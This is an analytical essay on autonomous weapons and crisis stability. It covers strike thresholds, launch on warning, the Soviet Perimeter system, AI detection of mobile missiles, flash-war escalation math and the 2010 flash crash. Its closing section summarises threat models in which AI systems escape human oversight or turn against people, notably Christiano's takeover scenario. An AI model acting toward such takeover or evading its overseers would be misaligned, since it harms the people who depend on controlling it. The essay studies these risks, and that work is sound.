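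Commanders want to predict what their own machines will do, but an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour, according to *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, a Future of Life Institute post about autonomous weapons. Commanders might therefore give their machines more freedom to improvise, which would make the machines harder for them to predict too. Leaders may also find it easier to order an attack on an uncrewed machine, because nobody aboard will die, though it's uncertain how much this affects their decisions.

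### Is it cheaper to attack than to defend?

Turchin argued in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that shields usually cost more than the weapons they are meant to stop. Designers build shields against existing weapons, and newer weapons may soon make those shields obsolete. His example of a cheap attack is a raid on a Russian base in Syria by 31 homemade drones, which cost about $200 each and reportedly caused millions of dollars in damage. He also listed the weaknesses of defences against drones: lasers need a clear line of sight, guns have a short range, and a swarm can get through a net by hitting it repeatedly.

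The THAAD radar in Jordan seems to support Turchin's argument. Even if Iran had fired 50 missiles costing a million dollars each, which is only a guess, it would have spent a tenth of the radar's price.

It makes sense to fire a million-dollar interceptor at a $50,000 drone if the drone would otherwise destroy a half-billion-dollar radar. But the attacker may be able to send such drones every night until the defender runs out of interceptors. In the first days of the war, according to Avaz, Iran launched 1,072 drones and 196 ballistic missiles at the Emirates alone.

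Defence can also be cheap. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each, less than the Shaheds they destroy. Ferguson (2026) argued in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that "drone walls" of thousands of coordinated drones were defending Ukraine effectively, except against ballistic missiles, and could have protected US forces in the Gulf. He wrote this in June, before Russia's jet-powered drones became common. There is probably no general answer to whether attack or defence is cheaper, because prices change with each new engine or interceptor.

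### Golden Dome

The cost problem is especially severe for defences in space. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the development of a missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that includes interceptors in orbit. These are supposed to destroy missiles in the *boost phase*, while their rocket motors are still burning. After that, a missile can release decoys that follow the same path through space as real warheads, and existing American defences cannot reliably tell the two apart.

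Booz Allen Hamilton, an American contractor, proposed a system called Brilliant Swarms, with 1,000 to 2,000 satellites that would detect missiles and collide with them. The company said the system would cost $25 billion and each satellite would weigh 40 to 80 kilograms. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, calculated that satellites this light could not intercept missiles. The part that homes in on the missile would weigh about 30 kilograms without its fuel, and each satellite would also need a rocket powerful enough to leave its orbit and reach the missile in time.

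Wright says that American and Russian solid-fuel missiles burn out about three minutes after launch, and that engineers could design missiles that burn out in less than one. Such a short burn might leave no time for a person to approve shooting them down.

Satellites circle the Earth, so even if they all worked perfectly, only a few would be close enough to any launch site at a given moment. An attacker can overwhelm those few by launching many missiles together. Suppose 10 out of 2,000 satellites are within reach of the site, and each can stop one missile. To stop 11 missiles, the defender would need 11 satellites within reach at all times, which would take another 200 in orbit. At Booz Allen's average price of $12.5 million per satellite, countering that one extra missile would cost $2.5 billion.

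The attacker could also destroy the satellites first. Wright points out that cheap short-range missiles could hit satellites in low orbits before they passed over the launch site, leaving a gap in the defence. A satellite that can stop one long-range missile is worth attacking if destroying it costs less than adding another long-range missile, so these satellites would be good targets. Jamming the signals between them might have a similar effect.

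Supporters could reply that an enemy who had to shoot down satellites before launching its missiles would give up surprise, which might well make some enemies hesitate. But the United States would still have to find a way to use the warning, and launching replacement satellites would take much longer than the attacker needed to send missiles through the gap.

### The security dilemma

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond with weapons of their own. Defensive machines can cause this problem even if the government that buys them has no plans to attack anyone.

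In 1981, for example, Syria moved anti-aircraft missiles into the Bekaa Valley in Lebanon after Israel had shot down two Syrian helicopters over Lebanon. Syria could reasonably describe the missiles as protection for its troops. Ivry thought that Syria was "crossing the red line", because the missiles restricted Israeli reconnaissance and threatened Israel's control of the air near its border. According to the CIA, Israel had already warned Syria not to put such missiles in Lebanon. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that anti-aircraft missiles could also protect other missiles able to hit Israeli territory.

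In 1973, Egypt used defensive missiles to protect an attack. Its army crossed the Suez Canal under cover of anti-aircraft batteries, which kept Israeli aircraft from supporting the first counterattacks. On 14 October the Egyptians advanced beyond this cover, lost 28 aircraft in a day and had to stop. Before the war, an Israeli observer would have had trouble telling whether the batteries were there to defend Egypt or to make an invasion possible, because they could do both.

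Nuclear missile shields create a more dangerous version of the problem. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 20. If the other country fires everything, 80 missiles get through, and the shield does little good. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 80 of its rival's missiles on the ground, the rival has only 20 left to retaliate with, and the shield can stop them all. The rival may therefore see even a weak shield as preparation for an attack.

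The rival could respond by building more missiles or making them harder to intercept. Wright describes reports that Russia's new Yars-M missile gives each warhead its own propulsion unit, partly to make missile defence harder. An interceptor satellite also raises suspicion, because a machine that can collide with an accelerating rocket could presumably also hit an ordinary satellite on a predictable orbit.

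Robots could make defensive and offensive weapons even harder to distinguish. A foreign observer can estimate an anti-aircraft missile's range from its size, but cannot see whether a drone's software allows it to attack only other drones in flight or also trucks and parked aircraft. The owner could also change that software overnight.

### What would weaken the loop?

Spreading a defence over many small units makes each one less worth attacking. Twenty defenders that can each intercept one shot provide as many interceptions as ten that can each intercept two, but disabling one of the twenty removes only one interception. If that takes a missile, the attacker gains nothing. An interceptor drone that destroys itself along with its target is this kind of defender. *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995) found that numbers were the most consistent advantage a fleet could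 have. If each ship on one side has twice the striking power, defences and toughness of each enemy ship, the enemy can match it with twice as many ships.

The sensors have to be spread out too. If a thousand interceptor drones depend on one radar, that radar is a very valuable target. Ukraine's air defences use thousands of microphones to track drones by their sound. Each microphone is worth little to an attacker and transmits no signal that a missile could home in on.

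Hiding the machines means an attacker needs more shots to destroy them. *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an earlier model of ships fighting truck-mounted missile launchers on land. The trucks were fragile and could not shoot down incoming missiles, but they were partly concealed, so the ships had to fire at the area where they might be. If a launcher could be in any of 20 places, an attacker who checked the result after each shot would need about ten shots on average to hit it, even if it never moved. In the example, a launcher with 2 interceptors is worth far fewer shots than that. Concealment works less well for a radar, because it has to transmit.

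Dummy launchers help for the same reason, since the attacker may use up a missile on each one. Analysts who use the salvo equations count decoys and jamming as part of the defence, as CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* does.

Toughness is useful because the attacker cannot jam it. If it took 4 hits instead of 2 to disable each of the 10 defenders in the original example, the attack would disable only 2 or 3 of them instead of 5. If the attacker had first disabled 5 sets of interceptors, the extra toughness would reduce the losses from all 10 defenders to 5. Hughes called this quality *staying power* and noted that bad tactics and surprise affect it less than they affect a ship's other strengths. Concrete shelters and spare radars provide something similar on land, and they alarm a neighbour much less than new missiles would because nobody can attack a city with them.

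Short range can also reassure a neighbour. A gun with a range of two kilometres cannot threaten the neighbour's capital, and if it is fixed beside a power station, it cannot advance with an army. The Syrian batteries in Lebanon caused alarm partly because they were mobile and could reach aircraft near the Israeli border.

Cheap drones make this kind of reassurance difficult. An interceptor drone with a larger battery and new software might be able to cross a border and hit a parked aircraft. Scattering and hiding thousands of these drones would make them poor targets, but would also prevent a worried neighbour from counting them or finding out what they could do.

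## When does the fear of a fast first strike make it attractive to strike first?

A government that cannot count its neighbour's drones, or find out what they could do, has to guess how likely an attack is. The guess matters most when attacking first would greatly reduce a country's losses. In that case a government might start a war it does not want because it fears its neighbour is about to attack, and the neighbour might do the same.

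In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied this problem for nuclear war, asking whether two rational sides could end up at war because each feared the other's fear. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and either belief gives him a reason to shoot first.

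### The strike threshold

Suppose a government cares only about minimising its losses. Being struck first would cost it L, striking first would cost it S, and if nobody attacks it loses nothing. If it puts the chance of being attacked at p, waiting costs p × L on average, while striking costs S. It therefore does better to strike when

p > S ÷ L

If L is 100 and S is 80, the threshold is 0.8, so the government should wait unless it is at least 80% sure that an attack is coming. If S is only 20, the threshold falls to 0.2. The difference between L and S is the *first-strike advantage*, which is 20 in the first case and 80 in the second.

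These figures could come from two countries with 100 missiles each, where every missile that lands does 1 unit of damage. If a first strike would destroy 20 of the enemy's missiles, the enemy would retaliate with the other 80, so S is 80. If it would destroy 80, S is 20. A government's threshold therefore depends mainly on how well the *enemy's* weapons can survive a first strike.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the American research institute RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) also accounts for the heavy losses a country can suffer without an all-out war, through defeat in a smaller war or an uprising at home. If these losses come to N, the threshold becomes (S − N) ÷ (L − N). When L is 100 and S is 80, a government that already expects to lose 60 without an all-out war has a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8,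 which makes it more dangerous even though no country's missiles have changed.

Ellsberg used this reasoning to argue against a plan to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would add only slightly to what the Soviet Union would suffer if it struck first, because it could destroy most of them before launch, but much more to what it would suffer if the United States struck first. If they raised the Soviet S from 80 to 82 and L from 100 to 160, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.8 to about 0.5. The United States would also have a new reason to strike early, since it would lose the missiles by waiting, and Soviet leaders would know this. Robotic weapons that hit hard but are easy to destroy on the ground would likewise give both sides more reason to strike first.

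Each side's knowledge of the other's threshold adds to the fear. Suppose two governments would each strike first if they put the chance of being attacked above 0.2, and both now put it at 0.1. An ambiguous report raises the first government's estimate to 0.15, still too low for it to strike. But the second government knows about the report and knows that another like it could lead the first to attack, so it raises its own estimate to 0.25, which gives it a reason to strike at once. The first government can follow this reasoning too, and so should see that its estimate of 0.15 was too low. If both thresholds were 0.8, the first government would still be far from attacking after the same report, and the second would have little to fear. Ellsberg suggested that this interaction matters most when both thresholds are low.

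The formula is more useful for comparing weapons than for predicting what a leader would do. No government knows L or S with any precision, and leaders may refuse to kill millions of people on the basis of an average. The formula also leaves out the better information that waiting can bring.

### Does fear really feed on itself?

Schelling found that the spiral of suspicion is harder to produce than it seems. In his first model, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and being surprised at −0.5. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking for no good reason, perhaps through madness or a mistake.

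If the chance is 20% on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both wait. The 20% chance remains, but fear doesn't increase it. If the chance is 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack for certain. The switch from waiting to attacking comes at 50%. If only one side's chance is above 50%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first attacks because it expects this. Under these assumptions, the result is either peace with some background risk or immediate war, without a gradual build-up of fear.

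Schelling argued that an imperfect warning system can make even a perfectly rational government behave like a nervous burglar. The more frightened the burglar is, the more likely he is to shoot without deciding to, and the householder who sees this becomes more nervous too. A government must choose how much evidence of an attack it needs before launching its bombers. If it demands a lot, it may miss a real attack, but if it accepts too little, it may launch after mistaking seagulls for bombers. When an attack seems more likely, it makes sense to accept weaker evidence. That increases the chance of launching by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to accept weaker evidence as well.

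How far the danger grows depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. If each extra percentage point of danger from one side adds half a point to the danger from the other, a scare that initially adds one point to the danger from one side ends up adding about 1.3 points to it and 0.7 points to the danger from the other. If each extra point added more than one point to the danger from the other side, the danger would keep growing until something else stopped it.

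Schelling found that two equally risky countries that had to have identical warning systems could both be safer with none. He explained that they would struggle to agree on anything like this because neither could see how much evidence the other required, which depends on instructions for a future emergency. Instructions written into a program would be just as hard to check. He therefore thought it might make sense for the richer country to pay for better warning equipment on the other side, although some improvements could tempt a government to accept more false alarms. He compared this to two distrustful business partners with separate locks on the same vault, where one should buy a padlock for the other if the other can't afford one.

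### How much should a government trust an alarm?

Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without an attack. Even with a sensor this accurate, the probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand.

In quiet times, the chance of an attack on a given day might be 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so only about 1% of alarms would be correct. In a severe crisis, the daily chance might be 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such days, there would be about 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms would be correct.

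The alarm is therefore most persuasive in a crisis, when leaders are already frightened and a mistaken launch is most likely. The chance that the alarm is real rises from 1% in quiet times, far below both thresholds in the earlier example, to 91% in the crisis, above both. Between these extremes, a government with a 20% threshold would act on an alarm once the daily chance of attack reached about 1 in 4,000, while one with an 80% threshold would wait until it reached about 1 in 250.

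The 91% figure also holds only if the sensor is as reliable in a crisis as at other times. If extra flights and military exercises raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, an alarm would be right only half the time.

Taking a few minutes to check an alarm can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a second sensor is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. If it detects nothing, the chance that the crisis alarm is real falls from 91% to about 9%. A system that fired automatically on the first alarm would respond a few minutes sooner, but without this check. The second sensor helps much less if the same fault or unusual event can fool both.

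### Three answers to short warning

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an essay about accidental war, Schelling (1960) argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm is dangerous because someone may feel compelled to act on it before finding out that it is false. Governments have tried several ways to deal with this pressure.

#### The mobilisation plans of July 1914

Before the First World War, the great powers of Europe planned to call up their reserves and send them to the border by rail as fast as possible. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to defeat France quickly and then move its troops east before Russia finished its slower mobilisation. Any head start for the other side could ruin this plan.

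The timetables were also hard to change. In late July 1914 Russia considered mobilising only against Austria-Hungary, to avoid alarming Germany. According to a New York Review of Books article on Paul Bracken's study of nuclear command, the general in charge of Russian mobilisation was horrified, because a partial call-up would wreck the plans for a full one. The Tsar ordered full mobilisation. A Russian general said at the time that "one has only to press the button" and the state would run like clockwork into war.

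Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted at length in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), uses 1914 to show how technology can reward haste. A country prepared for war by taking the same steps it would take to start one, so an enemy could not tell caution from aggression. Schelling contrasted this with an imagined Europe whose countries were islands a hundred miles apart. An invader's troopships would have been easy to sink, so even an aggressive government would have wanted its enemy to attack first.

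Historians now doubt that the timetables caused the war. Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, points out that Europe had come through a series of dangerous crises between 1905 and 1913 without a general war. He blames underlying rivalries, including German ambitions and French hopes of recovering Alsace and Lorraine. Austria-Hungary also spent more than three weeks debating before it sent its ultimatum to Serbia, so the pressure of the railways can explain only the last days of the crisis. But Gavin accepts that fast railways left less time for diplomacy and that decision-making institutions had not kept up.

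The first-strike advantage was also partly imaginary. Van Evera (1984) connected Germany's war plan with a widespread belief in the power of the offensive, but the First World War soon settled into trenches that neither side could break through for years. A government can go to war because it wrongly believes that striking first would give it an advantage.

Wars that begin mainly from fear of an imminent attack seem to be rare. In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. Schelling had described Israel's difficulty a year before that attack. Most of its soldiers were reservists who could not be away from their jobs for long, so once Israel had mobilised, it would have to choose between striking soon and becoming weaker.

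Some weapons create the same pressure. Bombers that take off during an alarm are safe in the air, but when they return they need fuel and their crews need rest, so they are more vulnerable than before they took off. The problem would be worse for a swarm of drones with an hour of battery life. A commander who launched the swarm as a precaution would soon have to attack or accept that much of the force would be on the ground recharging.

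#### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It makes missiles in fixed silos harder to destroy, because they may already have been launched when the warheads arrive. An enemy who believes this has less reason to attack.

Leaders must decide whether to launch while the evidence of an attack is still uncertain. Schelling noted that a force able to react within fifteen minutes might be a strong deterrent, but it gives leaders a terrible choice whenever they think they have a warning. Missiles cannot turn back as bombers can, so leaders must either launch and perhaps start a war by mistake, or wait and perhaps lose the missiles.

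A state can also keep its threat of retaliation alive by delegating authority to military commanders. As Bracken described the American system in the early 1980s, lower-ranking officers had authority to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with everyone above them. The New York Review of Books remarked that there was in effect a button, but that "destroying the button has the same result as pushing it". An enemy could not disable the force by killing the president, but it might also be unable to negotiate an end to the war, because it would have to deal with several separate commands.

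#### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed a third answer, a system called Perimeter, or informally the Dead Hand, which was supposed to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the leadership in Moscow. West Hawaii Today (2012), in an article about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, calls it "partially automatic". Perimeter includes rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, these rockets are modified SS-17 missiles that send the launch order to ordinary nuclear missiles in their silos.

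Accounts agree that Perimeter did nothing until someone in authority switched it on, but they differ on whether sensors or people then triggered the launch. Rijmenants (2010), drawing on an interview with the former Soviet official Vitaly Kataev, describes sensors that detected flashes, seismic shocks, radiation and changes in air pressure, and that could trigger the command rocket once the leaders had removed a block. According to David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system, the final step was left to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch the rockets only if they had advance permission, the sensors showed nuclear explosions, and all contact with the leadership had failed.

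In Hoffman's version of Perimeter, officers make the final decision and could in principle refuse to launch. In Kataev's, leaders make the last human decision before any bomb has exploded, and sensors then determine whether the system launches. The Soviet Union may have considered the fully automatic design but built the one that relied on officers. Outsiders can't settle the question from interviews alone, and the system may also have changed. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* reports that Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that Perimeter was working and had been improved, but he did not explain what the improvements were.

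Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet source told Wired that the system was meant partly to restrain their own side. A leader who saw an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait. If the warning was false, no bombs would explode and nothing more would happen, but if it was real, retaliation would follow even if he was dead. Automation used this way gives a person more time, provided that the sensors cannot mistake something else for a nuclear attack.

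Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, the system could calm Soviet leaders but not deter American ones. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which made a joke of this mistake.

### How a second-strike force removes the hurry

Launch on warning and Perimeter are both meant to guarantee retaliation when an attack could destroy the weapons or leaders needed for it. The other approach is to keep a second-strike force that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, which gives a government time to find out whether an alarm is real.

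This also gives the enemy less reason to strike first. In the example with 100 missiles on each side, a first strike that destroyed 80 gave the attacker a threshold of 0.2. If the defender moved its missiles to submarines and a first strike could destroy only 5, S would be 95 and the threshold 0.95. If it could destroy none, the attacker would gain nothing by going first, even if it was certain that war was coming. When neither side would gain by going first, there is *crisis stability*. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that both sides could then safely follow the rule "When in doubt, wait."

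Some kinds of disarmament could therefore be dangerous. If a first strike destroys four fifths of a force, 20 missiles survive from a force of 100, but only 4 from a force of 20. An attacker might be willing to accept retaliation from 4. Schelling warned that considering surprise attack could reverse the usual answer on whether to limit missile numbers. He saw a conflict between having fewer weapons, which means fewer accidents, and having enough secure ones that nobody needs to launch in a hurry.

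Submarines still need orders, and an attack on command centres and radio links might leave them undamaged but with nobody to direct them, the problem Perimeter addressed. They also do not protect a radar station or a drone base that an enemy could destroy in a conventional war. Schelling also recognised an argument for some instability, because governments that felt entirely safe from nuclear war might start more small wars, much as people sit less carefully in a rowing boat than in a canoe.

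### Could AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

A second-strike force works only if the enemy cannot find it. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that better sensors and faster data processing were making hidden and mobile weapons easier to destroy. AI could help find these weapons by searching satellite images or combining faint signals that no single analyst would connect. Edward Geist replied in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that the same technology could also help a defender deceive the searchers.

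Truck-mounted missiles are hard to destroy mainly because they can move before a warhead arrives. Suppose a truck can drive at 40 kilometres per hour in any direction, a warhead can destroy it from 3 kilometres away, and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts need 10 minutes to find the truck in a satellite image, it could be up to 27 kilometres away when the missile lands, and the attacker would need about 80 warheads to cover the whole area. If AI found the truck instantly, the attacker would still need about 44. The truck becomes really vulnerable only if satellites or drones can follow it continuously and a missile can change course in flight, or if the attacker can fire from much closer. Roads would make the search easier, while tunnels and dummy trucks would make it harder.

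Submarines are hard to find partly because searching a large area produces many false alarms. If a patrol area of a million square kilometres were divided into 10,000 squares, with a submarine in one of them, a detector that is right 99% of the time would almost certainly find it, but would also mark about 100 empty squares. By the time aircraft had checked them all, the submarine could have moved. If better software cut the false alarms to 1 in 10,000 squares, the attacker would have only about two squares to check. But software cannot find a submarine if no signal from it reaches the sensor, and seawater quickly absorbs light and most radio waves.

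An attacker would also have to find nearly all the submarines at about the same time. If it had an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it would have a 35% chance of finding all ten in a large fleet. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol, so the same attacker would have a 90% chance of finding its whole force at sea. Small nuclear powers are therefore likely to feel threatened by AI long before the United States does, and Horowitz expected such insecure countries to be the most tempted to automate.

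There is no public evidence that any country can reliably track all of a major rival's missile submarines, with or without AI. But navies would keep such an ability secret, and a government might fear it before it existed. If that government responded by preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, its rivals would have to plan for a mistaken launch, even if the submarines had been safe all along.

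## How could automated forces escalate without anyone deciding to?

Unlike a first strike that a government orders out of fear, a flash war may result from machines merely reacting to one another, without anyone ever choosing it.

### From an incident to an exchange

Suppose two hostile countries, A and B, face each other across a narrow sea. Both have automated defences along the coast, and both have given their machines some authority to hit back. One night a patrol drone from B loses its radio link and drifts towards A's coast.

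A's defences shoot the drone down. Their program also switches on a row of radars, in case more drones are coming. B's software registers a lost drone and several enemy radars that have just switched on. B's programmers wrote a rule that treats this combination as preparation for an attack, so the software launches drones that home in on radars. A's system now detects a real raid. It shoots down most of the drones and fires missiles at the trucks that launched them. The missiles land on B's territory, where a harsher rule applies.

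Every program in this invented example did what its programmers intended, and the sensors were accurate. The exchange began with an ambiguous event. A's response was a sensible precaution, but B's software had no information to distinguish it from the start of an attack. A false alarm could also set off the same exchange.

The exchange continues only if the programs on both sides are allowed to attack more than incoming weapons. Here, B's program could hit radars and A's could hit trucks. If both coasts were defended only by guns like the Phalanx, which fire at incoming weapons, the exchange couldn't continue.

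*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that there is already some willingness to automate retaliation. It cites MonsterMind, a system the US National Security Agency was developing when a leak revealed it in 2014. MonsterMind would detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure by itself, and a future version might have counterattacked without human involvement. There is no public evidence that it ever counterattacked.

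### A model of the exchange

Suppose A answers each attack with *a* times the force it met, and B answers with *b* times. A round consists of one answer from each side. If the first attack, by B, has a force of 1, then after *n* rounds the force of B's latest attack is

force = (a × b)ⁿ

If two automated forces each respond with 1.2 times the force used against them, each round of two responses multiplies the force by 1.44, and 13 rounds increase it more than a hundredfold. This takes 26 seconds if a round lasts two seconds. With the same response rule but an hour per round, it would take 13 hours, and the two governments could telephone each other and stop it in that time.

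If A answers with 1.2 times the force it meets and B with 0.8 times, each round multiplies the force by 0.96 and the exchange dies out. In the model, restraint on one side can therefore be enough to end the exchange, if *b* is less than 1 ÷ *a*. If A doubled the force each time, B would have to answer with less than half of what it met.

An exchange that dies out slowly can still do a lot of damage. If each of B's attacks has 0.96 times the force of its previous one, they take 17 rounds to fall to half the force of the first, and the two sides use a total of 55 times the force of the first attack. If B answered each attack with 0.5 times its force instead of 0.8, the total would be only 5.5 times.

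Restraint also depends on measuring the attack correctly. Suppose B's programmers set its system to respond with 0.8 times the force of each attack, but its sensors overestimate every attack by 30%. B then responds with 1.04 times the actual force, and the exchange grows a hundredfold in 21 rounds, even though B's government thinks it has a cautious system.

The model treats force as a single number, although one missile could hit either an empty drone boat or a command centre. It also leaves out that real programs would probably ignore small incidents and cap their response, that destroyed launchers cannot fire back, and that governments can change their rules during a crisis. Still, it shows that whether an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side answers, not how quickly. Speed determines whether anyone has time to intervene.

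### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Nobody has yet observed a flash war, so writers on the subject usually compare it to an American stock market crash. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical accident "with missiles instead of stocks", and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) uses the crash to show how little time people might have to correct an automated nuclear system.

The SEC and CFTC, which regulate American shares and futures, published the official account of the crash, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The main share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

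At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company had begun selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

The rule would have worked well if heavy trading had meant plenty of willing buyers. At first, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. But they soon began passing the same contracts rapidly back and forth, which the report called a "hot potato" effect, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This increased the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about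 35,000 contracts, and buyers' waiting orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise, although the fund still had more than half of its contracts to sell. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause had allowed traders to enter, change or cancel orders. The pause interrupted the loop and let buyers return, even though five seconds is too short for most people to work out why a market is collapsing.

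In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied a crash in which the E-Mini price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, then rose 6.4% in the next 23. Using records that linked each trade to the account that made it, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. As the price fell, the fast traders sold ahead of slower ones and used up the last orders at each price.

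Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the crash as a feedback loop between trading algorithms that amplified ordinary fluctuations. They leave out the sale that set it off. Someone at the fund company chose to sell $4.1 billion of contracts using a program that had no limit on price. Nobody decided to crash the market, but a more careful colleague might have questioned the decision to sell that way. The military equivalent would be delegating a task to an automated system without setting an important limit.

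### How far does the comparison with markets hold?

The crash is good evidence that programs can each follow their instructions and together produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is much weaker evidence about how a flash war would end.

The exchange could stop every E-Mini trader at the same moment because all their orders went through its computers, so a trader who had to wait five seconds knew that his competitors were waiting too. Two armies have no shared system that can pause them both. If A's machines pause and B's do not, B's next attack still lands.

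Even in 2010 the safeguard covered only one product, the E-Mini, and many individual shares kept falling after it had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. A truce between two fleets might likewise not stop software from attacking the ports that supply them. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but could be too short after a major news event.

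Markets can also recover by themselves, because a very low price attracts buyers who hope to profit, but nobody has a similar reason to step in between two armies as the damage increases. Exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone. CME Group called for common standards for cancelling such trades.

In other ways war is less prone to this kind of accident. A trading program trades all day, so it can join a crash at any time, while most weapons rarely fire. An army can make its program wait for very strong evidence before counterattacking, and in peacetime waiting does little harm. But when programs rarely act, their owners have few chances to find faults in them. The exchange had years of daily trading to learn from and had installed its safeguard before the crash, whereas the automated forces of two enemies might meet for the first time during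 a crisis.

### Where people lose control in three scenarios

Several AI researchers have written stories about how automated war could end in catastrophe. The stories are useful because they differ on when people could still have prevented the war, though they are not evidence that such a war is likely.

In a scenario by Hendrycks and colleagues, military leaders notice that AI systems make better decisions than people. Then a new technology makes attacks faster and harder to detect, and the leaders fear that a surprise attack would destroy their forces before they could respond. They give machines more and more control over retaliation. They know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their enemies to hold back. One day a system falsely detects an attack and retaliates at once. The other side's machines retaliate too, and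 the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

People in this story lose control when they authorise automatic retaliation, perhaps years before the war. After the malfunction, they can do nothing useful. Requiring a person to approve the first counterattack would probably have prevented the war, since an officer might have discovered that no attack had taken place.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a slower loss of control. Countries guard their borders with millions of drones and write their "red lines" into the drones' software. Leaders sometimes tighten these rules during negotiations to look tough. The rules cover only small areas at first, but the counterattacks are excessive, so one side's response to a minor violation crosses one of the other side's deeper red lines. In the model, *a* and *b* are both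 well above 1.

The leaders in this story notice what is happening, and some want to reverse it. They fail partly because reversal is difficult in practice and partly because it would make them look weak to their own people. The automated conflicts multiply until they kill almost everyone. Even with a faster telephone line between their governments, the leaders would have needed a way to back down without losing office.

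This ending requires much more than a flash war. The drones have to keep fighting as the people who own them die, which requires factories and mines that run without human workers. The story includes such an economy, and it is presented as a possibility that people can avoid.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control, imagines people losing much of their control before any fighting starts. In the world he describes in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), AI systems run factories and write most software. They would also fight any war, because decisions have to be quick and each side deliberately makes the conflict complicated for the other. Few people understand the most important systems, and AI does most of the checking of other AI, so people can no longer judge for themselves what their machines are doing.

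War has a smaller part in his argument. He worries mainly that many AI systems might turn against people at about the same time. A war is one shock that could make this easier, since people would find it harder to notice problems and intervene. He called his conclusions speculative and put their probability in the tens of percent. His scenario also needs machines with harmful aims of their own. Readers who doubt that AI systems would ever rebel still have a reason to take the other two scenarios seriously, because those need only programs that carry out bad instructions quickly.

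### Could militaries build such systems?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that the most frightening scenarios of autonomous robot armies "may be simply impossible". In his view, AI has succeeded in business because companies have plenty of data and fairly settled goals. Wars are rare and differ from one another, so there is little data to learn from, and the enemy tries to make that data misleading. Goals in war are also unsettled, because governments, generals and allies disagree about what a war is for and what risks to accept.

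His point that machine learning works best in slowly changing conditions applies directly to flash war. If AI weapons made war faster and more changeable, they would undermine the stability they rely on.

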